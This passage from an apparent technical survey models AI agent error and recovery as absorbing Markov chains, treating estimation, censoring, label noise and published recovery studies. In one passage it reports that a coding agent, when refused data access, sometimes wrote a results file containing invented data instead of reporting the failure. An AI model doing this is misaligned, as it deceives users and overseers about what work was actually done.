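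A third approach is to let an algorithm group similar steps, as TraceToChain does using features such as the tool used or an error code. The resulting clusters have names like "plan", "tool call" and "retry", which describe what the agent is doing but not whether it is right. A confident step based on a false belief can easily be grouped with sound ones, so the chain has no recovery probability until someone decides which clusters are errors. *ATLAS* (2026) infers hidden behavioural states from whole traces instead of fixing explicit states in advance, which might separate steps that look alike but tend to lead to different outcomes.

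Substitutes that take less work have similar gaps. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the number of repeated transitions as a proxy for poor recovery. This would detect the agent that waited 81 times for Alex Turner, but it would miss one that failed in a new way each time. Predicates are a good choice for estimating r when errors are visible in the environment, but labels based on a written criterion still seem necessary when the errors are false beliefs.

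### When states can be merged

Every way of defining states merges situations that differ in some way. Merging is harmless if all the situations in a group have the same total probability of moving to each other group, regardless of how they move within their own group. A chain that meets this condition is called lumpable for that grouping.

The state "in error" merges errors the agent has noticed with errors it has not. Suppose the two have these probabilities:

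| From \ to | clean | unnoticed error | noticed error | failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unnoticed error | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| noticed error | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of error move to "failed" with probability 0.05, so the condition holds for that move. It does not hold for moves to "clean", which have probabilities 0.05 and 0.45. If noticing an error did not change the chance of repairing it, both of these probabilities would be 0.05 and the two kinds could be safely merged.

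With the numbers in the table, the merged state's recovery probability depends on how long the error has lasted. It is 5% at first, because every error starts unnoticed. It is 15% for errors that have lasted many steps, because about a quarter of those are noticed. The merged state is therefore not memoryless, even though the full chain is.

An analyst who merged the unnoticed and noticed error states would find an average r of about 0.117, because five out of every six steps in error are unnoticed. With q = 0.03, the merged chain gives the correct expected life of 131 steps. But it gives an agent that has just noticed its error a 70% chance of eventually recovering, when the correct figure is 90%. The average r also depends on how long the test follows each error and how easily the agent notices errors. A test that followed each error for only two steps would put r at 0.07. If errors in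 deployment were harder to spot, so that the chance of noticing fell from 0.10 to 0.02 per step, r would fall to 0.065 even though the agent could repair the errors it noticed just as well.

Real errors probably differ in this way. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted faults in agents' tools. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

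### Conclusions built into the absorbing states

The choice of absorbing states can determine one of a model's results before anyone collects data. If failure is the only absorbing state and can be reached from every other state, the probability of eventual failure is 1, even if the chance of failing within any 100 steps is only one in a million. Better data can change the estimate of how soon failure comes, but not that probability.

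In Dhodapkar and Pishori's experiment, only 2 of 67 code-debugging runs and 4 of 90 system administration runs ended in a safety violation, yet their pooled chain makes a violation certain from every starting state. This is because the chain has no state for runs that finish safely. The counts include those runs' moves between risk levels but not their endings. If the chain had a "finished" state, fitting it to the raw counts from the 67 debugging runs would give a 3% probability of eventual violation, which matches the observed share. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that in practice agents complete their tasks and stop.

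A model can predict that failure is certain even if it was built from runs that never failed. Analysts often add a small count to every possible transition so that a rare event doesn't get a probability of zero because the sample missed it. ProbGuard adds one to the count of each transition that its developers have not ruled out. If a chain built this way has no safe end state and the added counts make failure reachable from every state, it will give eventual failure a probability of one.

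## Estimating transition probabilities from labelled rollouts

Once every step has a label, estimating the chain is mostly counting. For each state, the analyst counts how often each state came next and divides by the number of visits. Suppose 100 episodes, all run to their end, produce these counts:

| From \ to | clean | in error | success | failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 3,800 | 120 | 80 | 0 | 4,000 |
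| in error | 100 | 280 | 0 | 20 | 400 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives q = 120/4,000 = 0.03, g = 80/4,000 = 0.02, r = 100/400 = 0.25 and b = 20/400 = 0.05.

In a Markov chain, the probability of all the records is a product with one factor for each transition, so q appears in it 120 times and r 100 times. The row proportions maximize this product, so they are the maximum-likelihood estimates. They depend only on the table, so two sets of episodes with the same table give the same chain, even if all the recoveries in one set happened on easy tasks.

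### A match that proves nothing

From a clean start, the fitted chain gives an 80% chance of eventual success, and 80 of the 100 episodes succeeded. The two figures had to agree, so the match is not evidence for the model.

To see why, let a_j be the number of episodes that start in transient state j, and v_j the total number of visits to j. Each visit is either the start of an episode or an arrival from some transient state i. The number of arrivals from i is v_i × Q_ij, because the analyst calculated Q_ij by dividing that number by v_i. Writing the visits and the starts as row vectors,

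v = a + vQ, so v = a(I − Q)⁻¹ = aN

The number of successes is the number of visits to each state times the estimated chance of leaving it for success:

successes = v × R_success = a × N × R_success

Dividing both sides by the number of episodes gives the observed share of successes on the left and the chain's predicted probability of success on the right. The same holds for failures. The inverse exists because every episode ended, so every state in the counts can reach an absorbing state.

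This argument requires only complete episodes, no smoothing, and a prediction that uses the same mix of starting states as the data, so it holds even if the process isn't memoryless. By the same reasoning, the chain must reproduce the average episode length, here 44 steps. Adding a "finished" state to Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain would therefore let it reproduce the observed 3% of debugging runs that ended in a violation.

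A chain can pass this check and still be badly wrong. Suppose half the tasks are easy and the agent completes them at exactly step 10, while the other half are impossible and it fails at exactly step 100. If the chain has a single transient state, "working", 100 such episodes contain 5,500 visits to that state, 50 successes and 50 failures. The fitted chain correctly predicts 50% success and an average length of 55 steps. But it gives an 8% chance of success within ten steps, and the true figure is 50%. It also predicts that half the episodes ending at step 100 will succeed, when none do.

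Checking the predicted success rate against held-out episodes is no more informative than checking it against the training episodes, because it only compares the success rates of two random samples. A useful check must involve something the transition counts do not determine, such as when successes and failures happen.

### How precise the estimates are

The usual way to quantify uncertainty in a row is to start with a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over proportions that add up to 1. A prior with parameter α has the same effect as adding α imaginary transitions to each destination. The posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with the real counts added to the prior parameters. With α = 1, the posterior for the "in error" row is Dirichlet(101, 281, 21), for moves to clean, in error and failed. Each entry then has a Beta distribution, which for b is Beta(21, 382).

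| Probability | Events behind it | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 120 errors | 0.03 | 0.025 to 0.036 |
| r | 100 recoveries | 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| b | 20 failures | 0.05 | 0.033 to 0.076 |

(The prior here allows only the three destinations that each row can reach in this chain.)

The interval for b is by far the widest relative to its estimate. For a rare event, the relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of events, which is 22% for 20 failures and 9% for 120 errors. Adding 10,000 error-free steps to the test's 4,400 would improve the estimate of q but leave b exactly as uncertain. Reducing the relative standard error of b to 10% would take about 95 failures, which at these rates means 475 episodes and about 21,000 steps.

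To estimate the uncertainty in survival, an analyst can draw q, r and b from their posteriors many times, calculate survival for each draw, and take the middle 95% of the results. A standard approximation gives much the same answer here. For an agent with these probabilities and no task to finish, the expected life is 220 steps, with an interval of roughly 140 to 340. Uncertainty about b alone accounts for about 70% of the variance. The chance of surviving 100 steps is between about 50% and 75%, and for 1,000 steps it is between about 0.08% and 5%. Survival over n steps is roughly e^(−hn), where h is the hazard per step, so a modest error in h becomes a sixtyfold difference in survival by step 1,000.

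If a transition such as failure never occurs in the test, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3 divided by the number of visits. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave language models chains of dependent tool calls and found that no call after a first mistake was scored as correct. For a model with 510 calls after a mistake, the upper limit on the chance of a correct one is 0.6%, but for a model with only eight, it is 31%.

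### Why to resample episodes and not steps

The Dirichlet interval treats every visit to a state as an independent observation, which is valid if the Markov chain model is correct. If episodes differ in ways that the states leave out, steps from the same episode resemble each other, and the interval is too narrow.

In the earlier example of 100 episodes of 100 steps, all 100 errors occur in just ten episodes, ten in each. Treating the 10,000 steps as independent gives an interval of about 0.8% to 1.2% for the error rate. But another sample of 100 episodes could easily have included five or fifteen episodes with errors. Allowing for that, the interval is about 0.4% to 1.6%, three times as wide.

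The bootstrap can reveal this by repeatedly drawing a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and refitting the chain to see how much the estimates vary. The analyst should draw whole episodes, since drawing single steps would split up the ten bad episodes and produce the narrow interval again. If the agent attempted each task several times, the analyst should draw whole tasks instead. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating agents on reasoning problems, resamples by problem.

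However, if no episode in the data ended in failure, no bootstrap resample will contain a failure either, and the interval for b will run from zero to zero. The Dirichlet posterior works better in that case, provided the analyst relies on its upper end rather than its mean.

### Smoothing and censoring

More data narrows all of these intervals but does not remove bias, and one source of bias is the smoothing that analysts use to avoid zeros. Suppose a chain has five transient and two absorbing states, and the agent visits one of the transient states 1,000 times without failing. Adding one count to each of the seven cells in that state's row makes the estimated failure probability 1/1,007. Over 1,000 steps at that rate, the added count alone produces a 63% chance of failure for an agent that does not finish first.

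The result depends on choices that have nothing to do with the agent. If the 1,000 failure-free steps are spread evenly over the five states, each state gets a failure probability of 1/207, and the chance of failing within 1,000 steps is 99%. If all the visits are to one state and the analyst adds 0.01 to each cell instead of 1, that chance is 1%. A run of 1,000 steps without a failure is compatible with any hazard up to about 0.3% per step, so the chance of failure over the next 1,000 steps could be anywhere from zero to 95%, a range that no single number can represent. ProbGuard adds counts only to possible moves, but that does not help here because failure is nearly always possible.

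Censoring lowers the observed recovery rate when runs stop while the agent is in error. Suppose r is 0.25 and b is 0.05, so the agent would eventually recover from 83% of its errors. If each log ends three steps after an error begins, the logs will record a recovery for only 55% of errors. Of the 1,403 errors in *When to Intervene?*, 678 were unrecovered, and an unknown number of these may have been censored in this way.

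Counting the cut-off runs as final failures would raise the estimate of b from 0.05 to 0.21 and, with q at 0.03, reduce expected life from 220 steps to 78. Instead, a cut-off run should contribute only the transitions it contains. Dividing recoveries by steps in error then still gives 0.25 for r. TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, follows this rule. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* warns that the rule can make the method's exit probabilities conservative. The rule introduces no systematic error if the stops are unrelated to risk. But if the harness stops agents that look stuck, the missing steps are probably those where recovery was least likely, and the estimate of r will be too high.

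### Label mistakes

When a labeller wrongly marks a correct step as an error, the log records an error followed immediately by a recovery. If this happens on 1% of the clean steps in the table of counts, the 40 false errors raise the estimate of q from 0.03 to about 0.04 and that of r from 0.25 to about 0.32, and lower that of b from 0.05 to about 0.045. Expected life stays at 220 steps because the mistakes change neither the number of steps nor the number of failures. But the analyst will think the agent errs and recovers more often than it does, which matters when deciding what to improve.

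The estimated share of errors that the agent recovers from is more sensitive to labelling mistakes. An agent with q = 0.03 that never recovers makes one real error per episode, after 33 clean steps on average. If 1% of those clean steps are wrongly labelled as errors, the agent will appear to recover from a quarter of its errors. Labelling a step in the middle of a long error as clean also creates a false recovery, followed by a false new error.

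Labels for agent runs are probably no more accurate than this example assumes. Rahman and colleagues had two people look for the first mistake in each run, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Language models did worse at the easier job of deciding whether a run contained a mistake. On software engineering runs, 39% of those that GPT-5.5 flagged contained no mistake, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the faulty ones. Newer models may do better. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models voted on which step had caused each of 1,496 failures, and they were unanimous on 766.

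A high agreement rate can also mislead when most labels are "no error". *AlphaDiana* reports that a language model and human annotators agreed on 88% of decisions about whether a run contained a given type of error. The kappa was only 0.54, which implies that they would have agreed on about 74% of decisions by chance.

An analyst who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the counts. But *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. The paper recommends correcting only where the calibration data cover the agent in question, reporting a range of values otherwise, and having people audit a random sample.

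A scoring rule can virtually guarantee an estimated recovery probability of zero before the test starts, as it did for Noorain and colleagues. Each of their tools transformed a number using constants that the model never saw, and a call counted as correct only if it matched a fixed reference sequence. After one wrong call, the model had a different number and no way to work out the reference values. In 580 opportunities, no run returned to the reference sequence, and the expected number of returns by chance was 0.006. A model that corrected itself 20% of the time would have produced the same record as one that never did.

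The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to estimate how much an earlier mistake reduces the chance of a correct call. It estimated a reduction of 92% for one language model and 73% for another, with fairly narrow intervals, and passed every technical check on the fitting, even though the scoring rule had fixed the true value at 100%. When they rescored the same answers by whether each call was right given the number the language model actually held, the estimated reductions fell to 15% and 32%, although both intervals are wide.

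### Corpora made only of failed runs

Many public collections of labelled runs contain only failures, because their makers wanted to study failure. Estimating a chain from them gives the wrong probabilities even if every label is correct. For the agent in the table of counts, the failed episodes alone would on average give these values:

| Probability | All episodes | Failed episodes only |
|---|---|---|
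| q | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| r | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| b | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Expected life without a task to finish | 220 steps | 47 steps |

These values come from multiplying each transition probability by the chance of eventual failure after the transition, divided by the chance before it. The chance of eventual failure is 20% from the clean state and 33% from the error state, so recoveries are under-represented by a factor of 0.20/0.33, which lowers r from 0.25 to 0.15.

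None of the faults recorded in the 95 failed runs of Wang and colleagues was fully repaired. This was almost inevitable, because their protocol recorded the earliest fault in each run whose consequences reached the final failure, which excluded any fault the agents had repaired. In 11 runs, people had previously blamed an earlier step than the one recorded, and in most of these the earlier step was a real error that the agents later fixed. So the agents did sometimes recover, but an analyst who estimated r from the main records would get zero.

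Cleaning the data can introduce a second selection effect. When preparing its 1,496 failed runs, *ReCast* removed any that had no usable answer or at most one step. Requiring an answer removes runs in which the agent stalls or runs out of budget. In Wang and colleagues' sample, a similar filter could have removed the 23 runs without an answer, including many of those in which the agent was stuck in error longest.

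### TraceToChain

TraceToChain, which Tran-Truong and Le presented in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* in April 2026, first converts each unlabelled step into a list of numbers, either from simple facts such as the tool used, whether the step was a retry and any error code, or by passing the agent's written reasoning through a language encoder. It then groups the steps by Ward clustering, which starts with every step in its own group and keeps merging the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. To choose the number of groups, it uses the silhouette score, a measure of how much closer steps lie to their own group than to the nearest other one. Each group becomes a transient state. The program counts transitions and adds one to every cell, so with m states the estimate is

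Q_ij = (count from i to j + 1) / (visits to i + m + 2)

The 2 is for success and failure. For m = 5 and 1,000 failure-free visits, this is the 1/1,007 calculated above.

TraceToChain reports both Dirichlet intervals and a bootstrap over whole runs. By default, the bootstrap keeps the original groups and assigns each resampled step to the nearest one, so it leaves out uncertainty about the states. Repeating the clustering for each resample gives wider intervals. In the paper, the two types of interval had similar widths, with medians of 0.110 and 0.097 for the chain named after ReAct, a common agent design. Similar widths are expected if all the runs follow a single chain. On real runs of mixed difficulty, the bootstrap intervals should often be wider than the Dirichlet ones.

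The program accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. The first checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves prediction of the next. The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions of time to success among successful runs. Timing is worth testing because matching the counts does not guarantee matching the timing. But the second test ignores failed runs, so a chain could pass it even if the hazard of failure, which a safety case depends on, were wrong at every step.

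For the held-out test, the researchers built seven absorbing chains named after agent frameworks and generated 400 runs from each. They fitted TraceToChain to 200 of each chain's runs and compared its predictions with the other 200. For each chain, they measured the largest gap between the predicted and observed probabilities of success within d steps, for any d up to 50. These gaps ranged from 0.018 to 0.053, with a median of 0.048. All seven chains also comfortably passed the test of success times.

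An error of 0.053 is about as small as this design allows. If roughly half of the runs succeed, the success rates of two random sets of 200 differ with a standard deviation of about 0.05, even if nothing is wrong with the model. The problem was easy, however, because every run came from a true Markov chain and each step carried an almost explicit marker of its state, with so little noise that the groups lay about 18 standard deviations apart. The test shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain from runs generated by one, but Tran-Truong and Le acknowledge that it does not show that real agents follow such a chain.

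The paper's success figures for ReAct are also inconsistent. One table lists the probability of moving from each state to success or failure at the next step. The two probabilities are close to equal in five of the six states. In "tool call", for example, they are 0.064 for success and 0.067 for failure. In "retry", they are 0.034 and 0.085. Of the runs that end from a given state, the share that succeed therefore ranges from 29% to 51%, depending on the state. Every run has to end from one of these states, so the overall success rate must also lie in that range, but another table lists it as 5.8%.

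Smoothing cannot explain the gap, because the interval for "tool call" implies about 300 visits, so one added count hardly matters. The tables also disagree about the largest eigenvalue of Q. In the table of exits, between 11% and 16% of visits to each state end the run, which puts the eigenvalue between 0.84 and 0.89. The table of eventual success gives 0.509, and it gives nine states instead of six. The tables for Reflexion, another agent design, also conflict, since the exits imply at least 55% success and the other table gives 7%.

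The two tables must describe different chains under the same names. Most likely, the researchers built one set of chains from published summaries of agent failures and fitted the other to simulated runs. They call the comparison of frameworks illustrative, and ReAct's 5.8% and its rank below the other six do not measure how reliable ReAct agents are.

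## How often agents recover, as measured

Published recovery rates for AI agents range from under 1% to 76%, partly because "recovery" can mean that the agent repaired an error, finished the task after making one, or took the right next action. The rates also depend on which errors the researchers counted, which episodes they sampled, how visible the errors were, and which models and tasks they tested.

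The chain connects the first two meanings. An agent in error repairs it before failing with probability r/(r + b). To finish the task it must then get through the remaining work as well, so

chance of success from error = r/(r + b) × chance of success from clean

With r = 0.25, b = 0.05 and g = 0.02, this is 0.83 × 0.80, or 67%. For the same agent, a study that counts finished tasks will therefore report a lower recovery rate than one that counts repairs.

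### Repairs of individual errors

ReInBench, the dataset used in *When to Intervene?*, comes closest to measuring r/(r + b) directly, because its labellers followed each error separately and labelled successful episodes as well as failed ones. They labelled 986 episodes on desktop computers and 273 on websites, and found 1,403 errors. Agents repaired 659 of the 1,202 desktop errors (54.8%) and 66 of the 201 web errors (32.8%). The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the longest took 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web.

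The gap between desktop and web is hard to interpret because all the web episodes came from one agent, SeeAct running GPT-5, and the desktop episodes came from three others. The web logs also had no screenshots, so labellers could confirm a repair only if later feedback or data about a page element showed it, and they probably missed some repairs.

Recovery differs more clearly between models. On desktop tasks where all three agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made 588 errors in 304 episodes, while Sonnet 4.5 made 343 in 339. Unless Claude 3.7 Sonnet's episodes were much longer, Sonnet 4.5 has both a lower probability of error per step, q, and a higher probability of recovery, r/(r + b).

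ReInBench counts both final failures, such as an agent declaring the task finished with the error still in place, and censored repairs as unrecovered errors. If b covers only final failures, 54.8% is a lower limit on r/(r + b) for the desktop agents, so r is at least 1.2 times b. For the web agent, r is at least about half of b.

The study also paired each repaired error with every later error in the same episode, which gave 613 pairs. Agents repaired the later error in 76.0% of pairs where the two errors were of the same type, and in 47.5% of pairs where they were of different types. The researchers suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. They may be right, but an agent that makes the same easy error ten times and corrects it every time adds 45 successes to the same-type figure even if it learns nothing. The 47.5% is slightly below the overall repair rate of 51.7%, so there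 is no sign that one repair makes an agent better at repairs in general.

### What counts as a mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* used a different definition, counting an agent as recovered if it solved the task after its first mistake. The study covered 2,518 runs: 1,851 on computer terminal tasks (labeled "computer use" in the paper), 565 on software engineering and 102 on bioinformatics. Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, with rates of 72% in software engineering and 19% in the terminal.

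For comparison, about 75% of all software runs and 37% of all terminal runs succeeded, based on the paper's counts. A first mistake barely lowered the chance of success in software but roughly halved it in the terminal. By the formula above, r/(r + b) is the recovery rate divided by the overall success rate, which is about 0.96 for software and 0.51 for the terminal. This assumes that mistakes are equally likely on easy and hard tasks. If agents make more mistakes on hard tasks, as seems likely, the terminal figure is too low.

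Recovery looks more common in a second study of terminal tasks. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs, 610 of them successful, by 21 combinations of model and harness. A language model drafted the labels and two people checked them. The agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. By comparison, only 23% of the successful terminal runs studied by Rahman and colleagues contained a mistake.

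The two studies used the same benchmark and had five models in common, and their agents solved similar shares of the tasks, so most of the difference probably comes from how they defined an error. Zhao and colleagues counted any problematic step, while Rahman and colleagues counted a step only if it changed something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Read literally, the last condition would make recovery impossible, so the annotators must have applied it more loosely. Under the broader definition, 27% of the runs with an error ended in success, and r/(r + b) is 0.79 instead of 0.51. The broader definition also raises q, because it adds small errors that agents usually fix.

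Rahman and colleagues also labelled individual steps as correct or incorrect. In the terminal, 5.3% of steps after a correct step were wrong, as were 58.1% of steps after a wrong one. Setting q = 0.053 and r = 0.42 from these figures would overestimate both, because the labels apply to each step and not to whether the agent is still in error. An agent with a false belief can make many reasonable moves in a row, and 88% of the failed terminal runs ended on a step labelled correct. Many of the correct steps that followed a wrong one therefore came from agents still in error, so r must be lower than 0.42. Similarly, some of the wrong steps that followed a correct one came from agents that had gone wrong earlier, so q must be lower than 0.053. Counting only first mistakes gives roughly one per 50 clean steps, or q = 0.02, if the average run lengths in the published benchmark hold for the whole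 collection.

### When an error becomes decisive

For each of the 1,184 failed runs, Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error, which determined the failure, and the "lock-in", the point after which the agent never got back on course. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median run lasted 27 steps. The median gap between error and lock-in was one step. There was no gap in 39% of the runs, but it was longer than ten steps in 239 runs.

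In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, which the annotators marked as the point of lock-in, it was building the site in the wrong directory. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository in that directory.

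An agent that understood that message could presumably still have copied the files to the right place. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that "unrecoverable" only means they saw no recovery, so the one-step gap does not show that agents have only one step to act. For the same reason, lock-in is a poor choice for the chain's final failure. If failure instead comes at the end of the run, the average failed run spent about 30 steps in error, and b is at most about 0.03 per step. Using lock-in would make b several times higher.

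Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed attempts took a median of 12. Only 18% of agents stopped soon after lock-in. Another 24% mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and their runs accounted for 39% of all steps after lock-in.

### Samples made up of failures

The lowest recovery rates come from restarting agents in the middle of their own failed episodes. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 184 long tasks on a simulated personal computer, with three attempts at each. If an agent failed all three, the researchers took its best attempt and found the earliest error that the agent never undid. They then replayed the attempt up to that error, or up to 25 steps beyond it, and let the same agent continue for as many as 100 steps. An agent counted as recovered if it then met every requirement of the task.

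Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 23.7% of its 139 restarts, GPT 5.5 in 21.7% of 69, and Kimi-K3 in 12.0% of 175. The other three agents, which ran on smaller open models, recovered in 0.4% to 4.6% of theirs. Restarts further from the error succeeded less often.

These rates are low partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of tasks from a clean start, and its 69 restarts come from the 27 tasks it failed all three times. Its chance of success on those tasks was presumably low even without the error. The 21.7% recovery rate therefore shows only that r/(r + b) is at least about 0.22 on those tasks, and it could still be high. The sample also leaves out every error that an agent undid by itself.

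Hu and colleagues also tested whether training can improve recovery. When they trained one of the small models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 examples of successful repairs, its recovery rate rose from 0.35% to 10.3%, and its success rate from a clean start rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training it instead on a similar amount of error-free work raised success from a clean start to 13.8% but left recovery at 0.35%, so practice at doing tasks correctly does not necessarily raise r.

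The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated are an even more selective sample. Almost all came from two systems in which several agents answer questions together. The agent at fault or its coordinator flagged a deviation in 17 runs, a tool or a checking agent did so in nine, and another agent did so in three, for a total of 29 runs (31%). No response fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. The protocol left out repaired errors, so this result is not an estimate of r.

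The annotations are more informative about how errors persist. In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. The language model that annotated the runs labelled 35 runs as ones where restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough, though the study reports no human check of these labels. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and a restored agent would have followed them again. A harness that returns agents to a saved state would therefore raise r for some errors and do little for others. The study had no successful runs for comparison, so it is unclear whether agents ignore evidence more often when they fail.

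### Noticing an error and finding it

Rahman and colleagues found that, within each kind of task, agents recovered at almost the same rate whether or not they ever acknowledged their first mistake, as judged by language models. The group sizes and the last row of this table are approximate because they were calculated from the paper's totals.

| Task | Solved after noticing | Solved without noticing |
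|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 76% of about 60 runs | 76% of about 200 runs |
| Terminal | 18% of about 620 runs | 16% of about 210 runs |
| Both together | 23% | 45% |

In the pooled data, noticing a mistake appears to halve the chance of success. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups creates or reverses a difference. Most of the mistakes agents noticed were in terminal runs, where they seldom recovered whether or not they noticed, so the pooled success rate for noticed mistakes mostly reflects those runs. An analyst who estimated a single r from the pooled runs could conclude that a harness should discourage agents from checking their work.

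The mistakes agents notice may be more serious than the ones they miss, so the comparison within each kind of task does not prove that noticing is useless. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by restarting agents from identical states with different hints. Their three strongest agents recovered in 18.0% of 383 restarts without a hint. The rate was 24.3% when the researchers told the agents that an earlier error existed, and 36.8% when the hint also gave the step, the application and the type of error.

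Visible errors are easier to find. Slips in carrying out an action, such as a wrong click, caused only 19% of the failures in that study. But when agents were restarted immediately after the error without a hint, 33 of the 48 recoveries were from slips. No agent recovered from a planning error without help. Visibility may also explain the high recovery rate in software engineering, where a failing test can expose a mistake the agent missed. Rahman and colleagues found that software engineering agents missed 76% of their first mistakes but still usually solved the task.

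Zhao and colleagues report that agents responded to at least one sign of an error in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in. Part of this gap comes from how they measured it, because failed runs typically had one step between the decisive error and lock-in, which left agents much less time to respond.

### The same error in a different message

The way a harness reports an error can by itself change how an agent responds. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on failed tool calls. Some of the failures were temporary, so the right response was to repeat the call. In the first experiment, the error text appeared in the tool's reply, as it normally does, and five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases; one of them never did. When the researchers removed the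 failed call from the conversation and put the same error text in a note next to the user's request, those five models almost always responded correctly.

A temporary fault needs no repair beyond repeating the call, so these percentages are close to a direct measurement of r at the first step after an error. The same model can have an r near zero or near one, depending on the harness.

Removing the failed call also made the agent less likely to stop when it should. An agent cannot fix some errors, such as a refused permission, and should stop and tell the user. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 95% of cases when the harness left the error in the tool's reply, in 2% when the harness removed the failed call and added a note with advice, and in 100% when the harness kept the call and put the same note in a new message after it.

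Woo and colleagues built this last version into the software that runs the models and tested it on whole tasks. On the ToolMaze benchmark, success on tasks with explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. The note included advice on whether to retry, correct the call or stop, so some of the gain came from that advice and not from the note's position.

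In a small trial, a data service refused access to a coding agent. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and wrote a results file with invented data in 33%. With another model, it did each in 50% of runs. For errors like this one, the harness affects whether the episode ends in a safe stop or a final failure, so it affects b as well as r. Advice to retry could also raise b if the first call was a payment that had gone through.

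### Turning recovery figures into a range for r

ReInBench's desktop figures are the best basis for a value of r, because they include successful episodes and give both the share of errors repaired and the time repairs took. Let c be the chance that the log ends at the next step while the agent is in error, for a reason unrelated to its risk of failure. At each step in error, the agent then leaves that state with probability s = r + b + c. In the chain, how long an error lasts is independent of how it ends, so the share of errors repaired is r/s:

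r = 0.548 × s

The median repair time gives a range for s. A share s of the repairs should take one step, and a share 1 − (1 − s)² at most two. For the median to be two steps, the first share must be below one half and the second at least one half, so s is between 0.29 and 0.50 and r is between 0.16 and 0.27. For the web episodes, with 32.8% repaired and a median of three steps, the same calculation gives an r between 0.07 and 0.10.

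Repair time depends on s as well as r. If agents failed sooner, their successful repairs would look faster, because the slow ones would never finish. A short median repair time is therefore weak evidence of good recovery. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had a median of two steps on the tasks they shared, although Sonnet 4.5 repaired far more of its errors.

This range depends on the assumption that all errors are equally easy to repair, which ReInBench's own data contradict. If they were, the slowest of the 600 desktop repairs with a recorded duration should have taken about 20 steps even at the lowest value of s, but it took 78.

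The range also assumes that unrepaired errors lasted as long as repaired ones. They probably lasted longer, as failed repairs did in the terminal runs of Zhao and colleagues. That would lower r, which is the number of repairs divided by all the steps spent in error. The table shows the size of this effect. It also gives the expected life of an agent with no task to finish and q = 0.03, for different splits of the 543 unrepaired errors between final failures and errors cut off by the end of the log.

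| Average length of unrepaired errors | r | Expected life, all final | Expected life, half cut off | Expected life, nine in ten cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as repaired errors | 0.16 to 0.27 | about 80 steps | about 125 steps | about 500 steps |
| 12 steps | 0.08 | about 90 steps | about 145 steps | about 590 steps |
| 25 steps | 0.04 | about 100 steps | about 170 steps | about 720 steps |

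A plausible range for r is therefore 0.04 to 0.27. The width of this range has little effect on expected life, which depends mainly on the ratio of r to b. That is the ratio of repairs to final failures, and it stays the same however long the errors lasted. Expected life depends far more on how many of the unrepaired errors were really final. Finding that number would require going back to the 543 errors and recording whether the agent had stopped by itself, done something irreversible, or run out of steps.

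## Memorylessness: whether the current state is enough

Most of the calculations so far assume memorylessness. If X_t is the state at step t, the assumption is that

P(X_(t+1) = j | X_t = i, X_(t−1), …, X_0) = P(X_(t+1) = j | X_t = i)

for every pair of states i and j and every history. In the three-state chain, an agent in error must have the same chance of recovering at the next step whether the error began one step ago or fifty, and whether it is the agent's first error or its tenth.

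Language models give a particular reason to doubt the memorylessness assumption, because at each step the model reads its context, which usually holds a record of everything the agent has done. If the state were the whole context plus the condition of the environment, the assumption would be true almost by definition, since nothing else affects the next step. But no two episodes would share a state, so there would be no repeated transitions to count. A label such as "clean" covers thousands of different contexts, and the assumption holds only if the differences between them don't affect the probabilities of the next label. The same runs can therefore satisfy the assumption under one set of labels but not another.

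Memorylessness can fail in several ways. An error may become harder to repair the longer it lasts, perhaps because the agent builds more work on top of it. An error may also make the agent more likely to err again, even after the agent repairs it. Or the label "in error" may cover both errors that are easy to repair and errors that are nearly impossible to repair, in which case the merged state is not lumpable.

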